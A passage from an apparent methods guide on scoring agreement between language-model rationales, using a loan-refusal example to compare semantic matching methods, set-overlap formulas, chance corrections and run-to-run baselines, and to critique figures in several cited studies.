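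*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two errors in these judgments. A judge can split equivalent answers, which exaggerates disagreement, or merge different ones, which hides it. The paper cites audits in which such grouping was about 94% accurate for short factual answers. Those answers are again mostly names and dates, so accuracy could be much lower for loan factors.

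### How far the methods disagree

Wullschleger and colleagues also tested the methods on real annotations, where up to five radiologists had described each of 109 chest X-rays in their own words and had also ticked findings on a fixed list. The ticked lists showed how well the radiologists agreed, with a kappa of 0.37. The researchers then tried to recover that figure from the free text:

| Method applied to the free text | Estimated kappa |
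|---|---|
| Identical strings | 0.00 |
| Shared words | 0.03 |
| Embeddings, two models | 0.17 and 0.18 |
| Models trained for entailment, two models | 0.09 and 0.28 |
| Language models, two models asked in two ways | 0.03, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.50 |

Counting only identical strings as matches would have suggested that the radiologists agreed no more than expected by chance. The closest estimate, 0.31, came from the language model Qwen3.5-9B when it wrote out its probability as a number. But the language models were also the least predictable. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate fell to 0.03 when the researchers calculated the probability from how likely it was to answer "yes" rather than "no". MedGemma, a small medical model, gave 0.50 with the first approach, which was too high.

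The ranking changed on a second dataset, of skin images. The true kappa was 0.19, and the calculated probability from MedGemma gave almost exactly that, although the same approach had given 0.12 on the X-rays. These were small models running without step-by-step reasoning, and today's leading models would probably be more accurate. But the results are a good reason to test a matching method on the material it will be used on. A useful test set would be a few hundred pairs of factors that people have marked as same or different, including many near misses.

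Speed also matters. On the same hardware, the embedding models processed about 1,100 pairs a second and the language models between one and two. The language models are fast enough for a few hundred rationales, but their slowness becomes an obstacle when a researcher wants a chance baseline, which involves comparing a great many pairs from unrelated cases. Wullschleger and colleagues therefore recommend entailment models, which processed about 100 pairs a second, as a compromise.

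### Chains of similar factors

If factor A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, but this transitivity doesn't hold for similarity above a threshold. For example, a short time in the current job is close in meaning to poor job security, and job security is close to steady income, but an applicant who has just changed jobs may still have had a steady income for years.

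This happens because, at a threshold of 0.70, two phrases match if their embeddings are less than about 46 degrees apart, and the angles in a chain of matches can add up to more than that. Suppose "job security" lies midway between the other two phrases, 40 degrees from each. Its similarity to each is cos 40°, or 0.77, so it matches both. But the outer two can be as much as 80 degrees apart, where their similarity is only 0.17, too low to match.

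Matches between factors can form chains. For example, "job security" may match both "job tenure" and "steady income" even though those two don't match each other. This may go unnoticed with only two lists, but it becomes a problem with ten runs of the same case, when the researcher usually wants to know how many distinct factors the runs cited and how often each one appeared. If the program puts everything connected by a chain into one group, job tenure and steady income become the same factor, and a long enough chain could connect missed payments to loan size. If it requires every member of a group to match every other, job security has to be grouped with either job tenure or steady income, and the choice may depend on the order in which the program reads the list. A language model's yes-or-no judgments can form chains too, because its answer for one pair may be inconsistent with its answers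 for the others.

The threshold is also hard to justify. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) grouped labels for public comments by embedding distance and acknowledged that they had no principled way to set the threshold beyond checking that the groups looked coherent. Reporting the overlap at several thresholds at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

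### One broad factor, several narrow ones

Suppose a third run of the loan case produces rationale C, in which the only factor is that the applicant's overall finances are too weak. "Overall finances" is similar to all three factors in A, so a loose method might match it with each of them. How much that inflates the agreement score depends on the formula.

Nguyen and colleagues count an entry as matched if it has at least one partner in the other list. They take the average of the two lists' counts, M, and calculate

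J = M / (|A| + |C| − M)

where |A| and |C| are the lengths of the lists. All three factors in A have a partner and so does the single factor in C, so M is (3 + 1)/2, or 2, and the index is 2/(3 + 1 − 2) = 1. One vague phrase gets a perfect score against three specific reasons. The same would happen with any pair of lists in which every entry has some partner.

*LLM-TA* (2025) compares themes that people and a language model drew from interviews with parents of children with heart disease. It calculates "Jaccard similarity" by dividing the number of pairs above the threshold by the number of possible pairs. Rationale C would again score 1 against A, with three matches out of three pairs. A further problem is that rationale A would score only 0.33 against an exact copy of itself, because three of the nine pairs match. Figures labelled "Jaccard" therefore can't be compared without first checking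 their formulas.

One-to-one assignment prevents the inflation by letting each entry have at most one partner. "Overall finances" can then match only one factor in A, and the index falls to 1/3. When there are several possible partners, the program picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. The standard way to find this set is the Hungarian algorithm. Here are some invented similarities for rationales A (rows) and B (columns):

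| | Late payments | Monthly obligations | Large sum | Steady income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.40 | **0.75** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Missed payments | **0.85** | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Short time in job | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | **0.55** |

The best assignment is in bold and has a total of 2.15. It pairs "short time in job" with "steady income" because the algorithm gives every entry in the shorter list a partner, even when the match is poor. Counting all three pairs as matches would give an index of 3/4, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.70 removes the third pair and restores the correct 0.40, so one-to-one assignment still needs a threshold.

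A simpler method matches the most similar pair first, then the most similar pair among the remaining entries, and so on. Early matches can force worse ones later, which lowers the average similarity. In a toy example from Wullschleger and colleagues, this method pairs "fatigue" with "asthenia" at a similarity of 0.90 and ends with an average of 0.80, while the Hungarian algorithm reaches 0.84. They found no significant difference between the two methods in a brief test on their data, and the choice will seldom matter for lists of three or four factors.

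One-to-one assignment can also be too strict. *Position* (2025), on using language models to analyse clinical transcripts, notes that one theme from a model may correspond to several themes from people, although it also recommends one-to-one matching for scoring. In the loan case, a run might cite "high monthly debts" and "modest income" separately instead of the debt-to-income ratio. Only one of these can match the ratio in rationale A, so the other counts as a disagreement. Bringing the lists to the same granularity before matching them fixes this.

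### Assigning factors to a catalogue

A factor catalogue avoids both chains and multiple partners. A person or a language model assigns each phrase to one name on a fixed list, and two factors match if they have the same name. Matching is then transitive, and ten runs are as easy to compare as two.

Using a catalogue moves the errors to the step where phrases are assigned to entries. If the catalogue had no entry for loan size, "large sum requested" would have to go under something like "affordability", where it would merge with the debt-to-income ratio. Overlapping entries cause false disagreements. If the catalogue contained both "existing debt" and "affordability", "debt-to-income ratio" could go under the first and "monthly obligations nearly half of income" under the second. Rationales A and B would then share only missed payments, one factor out of six, and their index would fall from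 0.40 to 0.17.

In Najera and colleagues' study, four models read 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits, and gave the main argument of each. When the models chose their own labels, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments, even after the researchers had grouped similar labels. For 78.3% of the comments, the models gave three or four different themes. Some of this disagreement seems to be only in wording. For one comment, the labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Access Difficulty", which could all describe the same complaint, and all four models agreed that the writer opposed the rule.

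With a catalogue of 17 arguments compiled by nutrition experts, full agreement rose to 29.9% and the share of comments with three or four themes fell to 12.4%. Najera and colleagues argue that the catalogue suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, since many comments make several arguments and the models had to pick one from a short list. The effect of suppression is hard to separate from the effect of removing synonyms, because the models redid the task with the catalogue instead of having their earlier labels sorted into it. The catalogue may also have caused some disagreement, because it had separate entries for food access, access to healthy food, nutrition, health, and the relationship between nutrition and health. The models matched a human's choice of entry only 41% to 70% of the time.

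### Free names against fixed names

Pawar and colleagues measured the effect of fixed names on repeated runs. They needed factor names that corresponded exactly to parts of the input, because they planned to alter those parts and see whether the decision changed. Before the main experiment they compared a prompt that let models name factors freely with a matching prompt that supplied the permitted names. Each answer ranked three factors. The researchers repeated the query and counted the share of the three positions in which the text had changed:

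| Task | Free names | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Matching clients with financial advisors | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Rating the risk of prompts | 0.858 | 0.240 |

With free names, almost every position changed. The measure requires identical text in the same position, so it counts replacing "missed payments" with "late payments" as a change, and it also counts swapping the order of two factors. The first three factors in A and B differ at every position, so the instability is 1.0. Fixed names wouldn't change that, because the two shared factors appear in opposite orders.

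Having fewer options under fixed names can't explain much of the improvement in the advisor task, which had 18 permitted names. A model picking at random would repeat the name in a given position one time in 18, for an instability of 0.94. The observed instability was 0.235, so with fixed names the models chose quite consistently. The free-name score of 0.929, which is close to the random figure, therefore greatly overstates how much the reasons varied. In the risk task, only three or four categories applied to each prompt. Random choice among those would give an instability of 0.67 to 0.75, and the models were still well below that, but by a smaller margin.

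Fixed names may also hide real differences. In the first task, advisors had a target generation of clients, and clients had financial goals that could depend on their age. One run might cite age because the client belongs to an advisor's target generation, and another because the client is about to retire. Both would report "age" and count as agreeing. Another permitted name, "other considerations", was a free-text field about the client's plans and could cover more than one reason. A supplied list may also steer the model towards the same few prominent entries each time, in which case the prompt produces part of the agreement.

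The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the removal of synonyms. A researcher could separate them by assigning the free-name answers to the 18 names afterwards. If the instability then falls to about 0.235, the original changes were nearly all changes in wording. If it stays well above that, the supplied list changed which factors the models chose.

### Granularity

Even a perfect judge of meaning has to know how finely to divide the factors. Nothing in the rationales settles whether job tenure and steady income are two factors or two aspects of one. The same two loan rationales can receive very different scores:

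| How the factors are divided | In both lists | In either list | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late and missed payments kept separate | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Late and missed payments treated as one factor | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Job tenure and steady income also merged into "employment and income" | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| The same merger, but matches must have the same direction | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Only two factors, "credit history" and "ability to repay" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

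Merging "short time in the job" and "steady income" into one factor, "employment and income", raises the score from 0.40 to 0.75. Many people would find this merger reasonable, but the agreement it creates is false, because rationale A cites the short time in the job as a reason to refuse and rationale B cites the steady income in the applicant's favour. Requiring factors to match in direction splits the merged factor back into two entries and returns the score to 0.40.

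Checking the direction catches a wrong merge only when the two directions differ. If B had cited a low income, the merged factor would have counted against the applicant in both rationales, and the score would have stayed at 0.75 even though a new job and a low income are different problems. Very broad factors may have no single direction. In the last row, B's "ability to repay" combines high monthly obligations and a large loan, which count against the applicant, with steady income, which counts in favour.

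Merging factors can also lower the score. If the debt-to-income ratio and missed payments both became "existing debts", the two factors that A and B share would become one, leaving one shared factor out of four and an index of 0.25. Merging raises the score when it joins factors that each appeared in only one list, and lowers it when it joins factors that both lists already shared. Its effect on a whole dataset is therefore hard to predict.

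Whether to treat two factors as the same depends on what the score is for. An applicant deciding what to fix needs to know whether the problem is the new job or the size of the income, so an audit of refusal letters should count these as separate factors. A lender checking whether its model considers employment at all could merge them. The researcher should choose the granularity before seeing the scores and ideally report a finer and a coarser version as well, since two models might share 0.4 of their factors at one level and 0.75 at the next.

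### How much of a low overlap is wording

These problems bear on a result from Bolla and colleagues, who gave six models 150 questions from a medical licensing exam, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. Each response contained a passage of reasoning, a list of three to five key clinical factors, and an answer. Across runs of the same model, the average Jaccard index of the factor lists was between about 0.03 and 0.14, depending on the model, while the embedding similarity of the reasoning passages was between 0.66 and 0.89. Between different models, the answers agreed 81.2% of the time, but the factor lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.088. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma gave the same answer to 94% of the questions, but their factor lists had a Jaccard index of 0.09.

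The gap between the embedding scores and the factor scores arises partly because embedding scores compare the passages, while factor scores compare the lists of factors. The two scores also rank the models differently. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest embedding similarity, at 0.66, but one of the higher factor overlaps, at 0.11. GLM-4.7-Flash had an embedding similarity of 0.83 and a factor overlap of 0.03.

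The larger question is how the researchers decided that two concepts were the same, since the models named concepts freely and the paper describes no synonym matching. In a worked example about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini cited "Congenital Dysmorphic Features", "Cardiac Anomalies" and "DiGeorge Syndrome (22q11.2 deletion)", among others. Another run could easily have produced "cleft palate", "single overriding great vessel" and "22q11.2 deletion syndrome". A clinician would see almost the same evidence in both lists, but exact string matching would give them an index of 0.

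A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose both lists have the same length, a share s of each list's concepts really appears in the other, and two mentions of the same concept have identical wording with probability w. String matching then finds only s × w of the concepts in both lists, and the index is roughly

sw / (2 − sw)

An index of 0.088 corresponds to an sw of about 0.16. The true overlap depends on how often the wording coincides:

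| Chance that a shared concept has identical wording | Share of concepts really in common | True Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.19 |
| 30% | 54% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 81% | 0.68 |
| 16% | 100% | 1.00 |

If models used the same words for a shared concept about one time in six, they could have cited exactly the same evidence and still scored 0.088. The true value is probably somewhere in the middle of the table. Most models would use the standard name for some medical concepts, such as "hypoparathyroidism", but could phrase others, such as "Congenital Dysmorphic Features", in many ways. The models probably also cited some different evidence, because an exam question may describe many findings and they listed only three to five.

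Repeated runs of the same model also hardly agreed, which is another reason to suspect the wording. The six scores for repeated runs average about 0.07, slightly below the 0.088 between different models. If the scores mainly reflected differences in medical reasoning, runs of the same model should agree more than runs of different models. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may come from different sets of responses, but the result is what one would expect if inconsistent wording kept all the scores near zero.

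The 0.088 is therefore best treated as a lower limit on how much the models' reasons overlapped. The models may have reached the same answers for different reasons, but this figure doesn't establish that. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and the 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM, were also older and mostly small, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

The uncertainty would be fairly easy to reduce, because the factor lists already exist and the matching could be redone without querying the six models again. Two clinicians could mark a sample of concept pairs as same or different, and a language model tested against their answers could match the rest. One-to-one assignment would stop a phrase like "Cardiac Anomalies" from matching every heart finding in the other list.

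## Set-overlap formulas and the agreement expected by chance

After matching, each loan rationale is a set of factors. Rationale A has three, rationale B has four, and they share two. Four common measures turn such counts into a score. Liang and colleagues used all four to compare GPT-4's comments on research papers with those of human reviewers.

| Measure | Calculation | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
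| Jaccard index | factors in both lists ÷ factors in either | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Sørensen-Dice coefficient | twice the factors in both ÷ the sum of the two lengths | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Overlap coefficient | factors in both ÷ length of the shorter list | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Hit rate of A | factors in both ÷ length of A | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Hit rate of B | factors in both ÷ length of B | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The Dice coefficient is the harmonic mean of the two hit rates, so it equals F1. It also equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so the two measures always rank pairs of rationales in the same order. Their averages can still rank models differently. If two pairs from one model have Jaccard indices of 0 and 1, and two pairs from another model both have 0.45, the first model has the higher mean Jaccard index (0.50 against 0.45) but the lower mean Dice coefficient (0.50 against 0.62).

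The hit rate is the only one of the four measures that can change when the two lists are swapped, which makes it suitable for comparisons with a reference. The hit rate of an expert's list is the share of the expert's factors that the model found, and the hit rate of the model's list is the share of its factors that the expert also gave. Liang and colleagues' main results are hit rates. On papers in the Nature family of journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment by a given human reviewer, and 28.58% of one human reviewer's comments matched another's. To make the two figures comparable, Liang and colleagues cut the first reviewer's list to the number of comments GPT-4 had made on the same paper. The cut matters because a long list often ends with minor points that nobody else raises, although their results were similar without it.

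### When one list is much longer

Suppose another run of the loan case lists twelve factors, including all three from rationale A. The Jaccard index between this list and A is 3/12, or 0.25, and the Dice coefficient is 6/15, or 0.40. The overlap coefficient and the hit rate of A are both 1.00. The long list therefore agrees with A less than B does by the Jaccard index, but perfectly by the overlap coefficient.

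Either result can be useful. An applicant who received the long list would learn everything in rationale A, but would not know which three of the twelve problems to fix. The overlap coefficient ignores the extra nine factors, so a model can get a perfect score by listing as many factors as possible. The Jaccard index counts all nine as disagreement, even if the shorter rationale left them out only for brevity. The index's maximum is the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one, so A and B score 0.40 out of a possible 0.75.

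Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, reports the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient for a task in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to pick out genes from a table of statistical results. In one version, 35 genes were within the specified range of significance. Gemini's answer had a Jaccard index of 0.28 with the correct list and an overlap coefficient of 1.00, which means that one list contained the other. Gemini seems to have returned all 127 genes in a wider range used for other versions of the task, since a list of 127 genes that included the 35 correct ones would have a Jaccard index of 35/127, or 0.28. GPT-5.2 had a higher Jaccard index than Gemini (0.47) but a lower overlap coefficient (0.74), although Riasat writes that the two measures rank the models in the same order.

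### Empty lists

If both lists are empty, every formula in the table divides 0 by 0. In another version of Riasat's task, no gene met the threshold, so the correct answer was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini returned nothing and received a Jaccard index of 1.00 and no overlap coefficient, which is reasonable. Claude's Jaccard index was 0.00, so it must have returned at least one gene. The paper calls this a failure to recover the significant genes, although there were none.

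An empty list of cited factors usually means that the rationale was too vague to contain one ("the application does not meet our lending criteria") or that the extractor failed. Two vague refusals don't agree on reasons, and giving them a score of 1 would reward vagueness. It is better to leave pairs with two empty lists out of the average and report how many there were. If only one list is empty, the Jaccard index is 0, but the number of these pairs is also worth reporting because a missing reason is different from a conflicting one.

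Failed runs should not count as empty lists. Song (2026) studied language models as code reviewers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* and found 14 sessions that had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. The original scoring had treated them as reviews that found no errors. Eight of the failures came from one Gemini 2.5 Flash setting, and excluding them raised its F1 from 24.6% to 27.0%.

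### More than two rationales

Suppose the lender runs the application a third time and gets rationale D, which cites missed payments, loan size and the short time in the current job. The Jaccard index is 0.40 for A and B, 0.50 for A and D, and 0.40 for B and D, so the mean pairwise overlap is 0.43. Agreement can also be measured as the share of all cited factors that appear in every rationale. Only one of the five factors, missed payments, appears in all three, so this share is 0.20.

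The share of factors cited in every run falls as the number of runs grows, even if the model is no less consistent. A factor that the model cites 90% of the time has a 73% chance of appearing in all of three runs, but only a 35% chance of appearing in all of ten. Two such shares are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

Mean pairwise overlap doesn't have this problem, but it can hide a split between groups of runs. If five of ten runs give one list and the other five give a completely different list, 20 of the 45 pairs match perfectly and 25 have nothing in common. The mean is 0.44, almost the same as for A, B and D, where every pair partly agrees. Counting how many runs cite each factor reveals the difference. The 45 pairs are also not independent, because each run appears in nine of them, so a margin of error should come from resampling whole runs or cases.

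Agreement coefficients are a third option. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within cases with the disagreement in the whole dataset:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two rationales for the same case, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two rationales in the dataset, regardless of case. The distance can be 1 minus the Jaccard index. If the average distance were 0.60 for rationales about the same application, as it is for A and B, and 0.80 for any two rationales in the dataset, alpha would be 1 − 0.60/0.80, or 0.25. Alpha has to be calculated over many cases, because you can't tell from a single loan application how far apart rationales usually are.

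Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed a different measure for annotators who can give an item several labels. MASI multiplies the Jaccard index by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rationales A and B score 0.40 × 1/3, or 0.13. A rationale citing only missed payments would have a lower Jaccard index with A (0.33) but a higher MASI score (0.33 × 2/3, or 0.22). MASI therefore penalizes an incomplete list less than a conflicting one. That suits refusal letters fairly well, because an applicant who hears only about the missed payments still gets part of the same advice.

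McDonald's *Multi-label agreement* provides code for calculating alpha with MASI. In the worked example, three people label 11 items and alpha is 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.74. Eleven items are too few to distinguish poor agreement from good. The code also shuffles the labels 500 times and recalculates alpha, which shows what values to expect by chance. The choice of distance changes the result, so an alpha of 0.40 with MASI is not the same level of agreement as an alpha of 0.40 with Jaccard distance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn that coefficients of this type are often more appropriate than simpler ones but harder to interpret.

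### Separating results by decision

An average overlap over all cases mixes pairs of rationales that explain the same decision with pairs that explain opposite ones. Suppose two models share half of their factors when they make the same decision and a fifth when they don't. Their average overlap is 0.44 if they agree on 80% of applications, and 0.38 if they agree on 60%. The average falls only because the models make the same decision less often, so the drop doesn't show weaker agreement about reasons.

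Overlap also means something different in each group. When two models reach the same decision, low overlap means that they gave different reasons for it. High overlap on opposite decisions means that the models cited the same facts but weighed them differently. A researcher needs the overlap figure and the number of pairs for each group.

It also helps to separate shared refusals from shared approvals, because overlap can differ between them. In Liang and colleagues' data from a machine-learning conference, the overlap between two human reviewers was 23.5% for the best accepted papers and 43.8% for rejected ones. Between GPT-4 and a human reviewer, it was 30.6% and 47.1%. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which is plausible. Reviewers may also have listed more criticisms of the rejected papers, and longer lists overlap more by chance.

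### How much random lists overlap

If two models each pick k factors at random from a catalogue of n, each of the second model's picks has a probability of k/n of being on the first model's list. The expected number of shared factors is therefore k × k/n, or k²/n. Dividing by k gives the expected feature agreement, k/n.

With a catalogue of 20 factors, the results are:

| Factors in each list | Expected number shared | Expected feature agreement | Approximate Jaccard index |
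|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 11.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The values in the last column come from putting the expected number of shared factors into the Jaccard formula. The true average Jaccard index is slightly higher for the shorter lists, at 0.09 and 0.34, because the index rises faster than the number of shared factors.

Two models that each pick 15 factors at random therefore have a Jaccard index of about 0.60, well above the 0.40 for rationales A and B. If a researcher changes the prompt from "give the three main reasons" to "give all the relevant reasons", the overlap will probably rise even if the models agree no more than before.

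### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, dealt with this problem for programs that choose which input features a prediction model should use. The programs returned different features on different runs, and the existing measures of stability favoured long lists. Kuncheva's solution has the same form as Cohen's kappa. For two lists of k features from n, with r in common out of a possible k, it gives

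(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

The result is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones, whatever their length. Suppose two models each pick five factors from a catalogue of seven and share four. The raw feature agreement is 4/5, or 0.80. But random lists would share 25/7 factors on average, or about 3.6, so the corrected score is (28 − 25)/(5 × 2), or 0.30. Two lists of five from seven must share at least three factors, so the only possible corrected scores are −0.40, 0.30 and 1.

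The formula is undefined if k is 0 or n, and Kuncheva suggests setting the score to 0 in both cases. When both models cite every factor in the catalogue, their lists are identical but contain no information about what either considered important.

Riasat's data include a more realistic example. Models chose the 20 most promising of 127 genes under two prompts. The first asked them to use both effect size and statistical evidence, and the second told them to go primarily by effect size. Gemini's two lists shared three genes. Random lists would share 400/127, or 3.15, on average, so the corrected score is −0.01, which means the lists overlapped no more than expected by chance. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 genes, for a corrected score of 0.82. The prompts set different priorities, so a model that followed them exactly could also have produced quite different lists, although Riasat treats the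 prompts as nearly equivalent in meaning.

### Lists of unequal length

Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length, but rationales rarely cite the same number of factors. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) reviewed 15 measures and found that none had all the properties they wanted. Some extensions of Kuncheva's index had introduced new faults. One gave a perfect score even when half of the lists left out a feature that the other half included.

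Their own measure starts from the individual factors instead of pairs of lists. If a share p of M lists cites a factor, its variance is

s² = M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p)

This is 0 when every list or no list cites the factor, and it is largest when half of them do. The measure compares the average variance over all n factors with the value expected from random lists of the same average length k̄:

Φ = 1 − (average s²) / ((k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n))

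Suppose the lender's catalogue has 20 factors. Rationales A and B disagree about three of them (time in the job, loan size and steady income). Each of these three factors has a variance of 0.5, and the other 17 have a variance of 0, so the average variance is 1.5/20, or 0.075. The two rationales cite an average of 3.5 factors, which is 0.175 of the catalogue, so the expected variance is 0.175 × 0.825, or 0.144. Φ is then 1 − 0.075/0.144, or 0.48. Adding rationale D raises Φ to 0.52.

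When all the lists have the same length, Φ equals Kuncheva's index. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of raters, if each rationale counts as a rater who answers yes or no for every factor in the catalogue. Researchers can use this connection to calculate confidence intervals and test whether one model is more consistent than another. Nogueira and colleagues also borrow a rule of thumb from the kappa literature that values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

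Nogueira and colleagues derive an average of 0 for random lists, but this holds only if the lengths are equal or there are many lists. With two lists of very different lengths, the formula subtracts too much. Random lists of 3 and 12 factors from a catalogue of 20 share 1.8 on average, which gives a Φ of −0.22. Cohen's kappa avoids this by using each list's own length. For lists of a and b factors with r in common, it works out as

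κ = (r − ab/n) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/n)

For A and B, this is (2 − 0.6)/(3.5 − 0.6), or 0.48 again. The two measures differ noticeably only when one list is several times longer than the other.

All of these corrections depend on the value chosen for n. With a catalogue of seven factors, Φ for A and B would be 0.14, and with 50 it would be 0.54. As n grows, the overlap expected by chance approaches zero and Φ approaches the Dice coefficient, 0.57. A researcher can therefore raise the corrected score by adding factors to the catalogue that no model would cite, such as the colour of the application form. If the models name factors freely, there is no catalogue, and the best option is probably to set n to the number of distinct factors in the whole dataset and also show the result for a few other values. The corrections also assume that every factor is equally likely to appear, which is seldom true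 of reasons for refusing a loan.

### The advisor and risk tasks again

The correction makes it possible to compare the two average overlaps from Pawar and colleagues, 0.676 for the advisor task and 0.729 for the risk task. Models named three factors in both tasks, but each risk prompt contained only three or four of the eight risk categories. If models cite only the risks present, their lists must be identical when there are three risks and must share at least two when there are four, since each list leaves out just one.

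Pawar and colleagues describe overlap as a score from 0 to 1 but don't give the formula, and they don't correct the averages for chance. The obvious candidates are the share of the three features in common and the Jaccard index. The table gives chance-corrected values for both, which are calculated from the published averages alone and are not Pawar and colleagues' own.

| Task and options | Chance level, share of three | Corrected | Chance level, Jaccard | Corrected |
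|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor task, 18 features | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Risk task, all eight categories | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Risk task, four categories present | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The second row is there because the prompt listed all eight categories, so the models could cite risks that the researchers had not inserted, and some probably did. If overlap means the share of three, and more than about 19% of the prompts contained just three risks, an average of 0.729 would be impossible unless models cited absent categories. The true chance level for the risk task is therefore likely between the last two rows. Prompts with only three risks would raise it further. With the Jaccard index, chance alone would produce 0.729 if 28% of the prompts had three risks, the rest had four, and the models cited only risks that were present.

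Agreement is no higher in the risk task than in the advisor task under any of these assumptions, and under some of them it is no higher than chance. In the advisor task, the models clearly favoured the same features. However, the averages include pairs of models that recommended different advisors from the pool of 13, and it would be useful to know the overlap for pairs that chose the same one.

### Why run-to-run overlap matters

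Chance is the lower reference point for an overlap between two models. The upper one should be the overlap between two runs of the same model, which is usually well below 1. Song's study of code reviewers shows how much difference this makes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Several models then reviewed them, three times in each condition. The average Jaccard indices of their findings were:

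| Reviews compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude, two new sessions | 52.2% |
| Claude, two reviews that each followed on from the writing session | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4, two sessions | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sessions | 55.1% |
| Claude (new session) and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude (new session) and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

The first four rows are needed to interpret the 46.1% overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4, which on its own would suggest that they look for quite different errors. Two sessions of Claude share only 52.2% of their findings and two sessions of GPT-5.4 share 59.3%, an average of about 56%. Changing the model therefore lowers the overlap by about 10 percentage points. The other 44 points short of full agreement are variation between runs of one model. For Claude and Gemini, the drop is about 17 points, so they seem to differ more.

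Song presents these figures as descriptive, and they warrant caution. Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors, so the Jaccard index between the largest and smallest lists can't exceed 0.52. Claude saw only the finished item in its new sessions, whereas GPT-5.4 and Gemini also saw the original request, so some of the drop may come from the prompt. Claude's records are also less reliable because they contain transcribed findings and no raw output. Many reviews found only one or two of the five errors in an item, so there were probably pairs in which neither review found any, and Song doesn't explain how those pairs were scored.

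The baseline also changes the answer to Song's main question, whether a second model is worth using. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors, against 64 for two reviews by Claude. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining different models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, they matched 76 errors against the mixed pair's 82, and the difference was not statistically significant.

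A run-to-run baseline is also useful because it contains the same measurement errors as the comparison between models. If the extractor misses a fifth of the factors, or the matching step fails to recognize paraphrases, both scores fall. In Bolla and colleagues' medical study, for instance, runs of the same model overlapped as little as different models did.

Pawar and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. In their test of prompt formats, about 76% of the positions in a list kept the same feature when a model answered again, so two runs shared at least that share of their features. The figure of 0.676 between models in the advisor task is lower, if it is a share of three. It also overstates agreement between different models, because four of the eight "models" were GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. The six pairs among those four averaged 0.827, and the other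 22 pairs averaged about 0.635. Agreement between different models is therefore lower than agreement between repeated runs by 0.13 or more.

The baseline runs need the same settings as the comparison, and a temperature of zero can make them misleading. Riasat's models ran at zero, and when asked to choose 20 genes from 127, each gave the same list in all ten runs, a run-to-run overlap of 1.00. Against that baseline, any difference between two models would look like a real difference in judgment. Yet Gemini's list changed almost completely when the prompt's emphasis was changed. Repeating the request in several wordings with the same meaning would give a more realistic baseline than repeating it word for word.

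## Comparing the order and direction of factors

Set overlap doesn't measure the order or direction of factors, both of which matter to the refused applicant. Rationale A puts the debt-to-income ratio first and rationale B puts missed payments first, so they suggest different priorities. Two rationales can also cite the same factor in opposite directions, one as a reason to refuse the loan and the other as a reason to grant it. The usual statistics for order and direction come from Krishna and colleagues' study of attribution methods.

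### What data scientists mean by disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features and considered two methods to disagree when those features differed. Nineteen also checked the direction of each feature's contribution, 18 checked the order of the top features, and 16 checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

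Almost nobody compared the importance values themselves. All but one of the interviewees (96%) thought values from different methods were not comparable, because LIME's coefficients are a different kind of quantity from SHAP's contributions, which add up to the predicted probability.

### The six metrics

Krishna and colleagues derived six metrics from the interviews. Four compare the top k features of two explanations, and the other two compare how the explanations order m features that the user chooses. The last column shows the metrics' values for rationales A and B, with k = 3 and the two shared factors as the chosen features.

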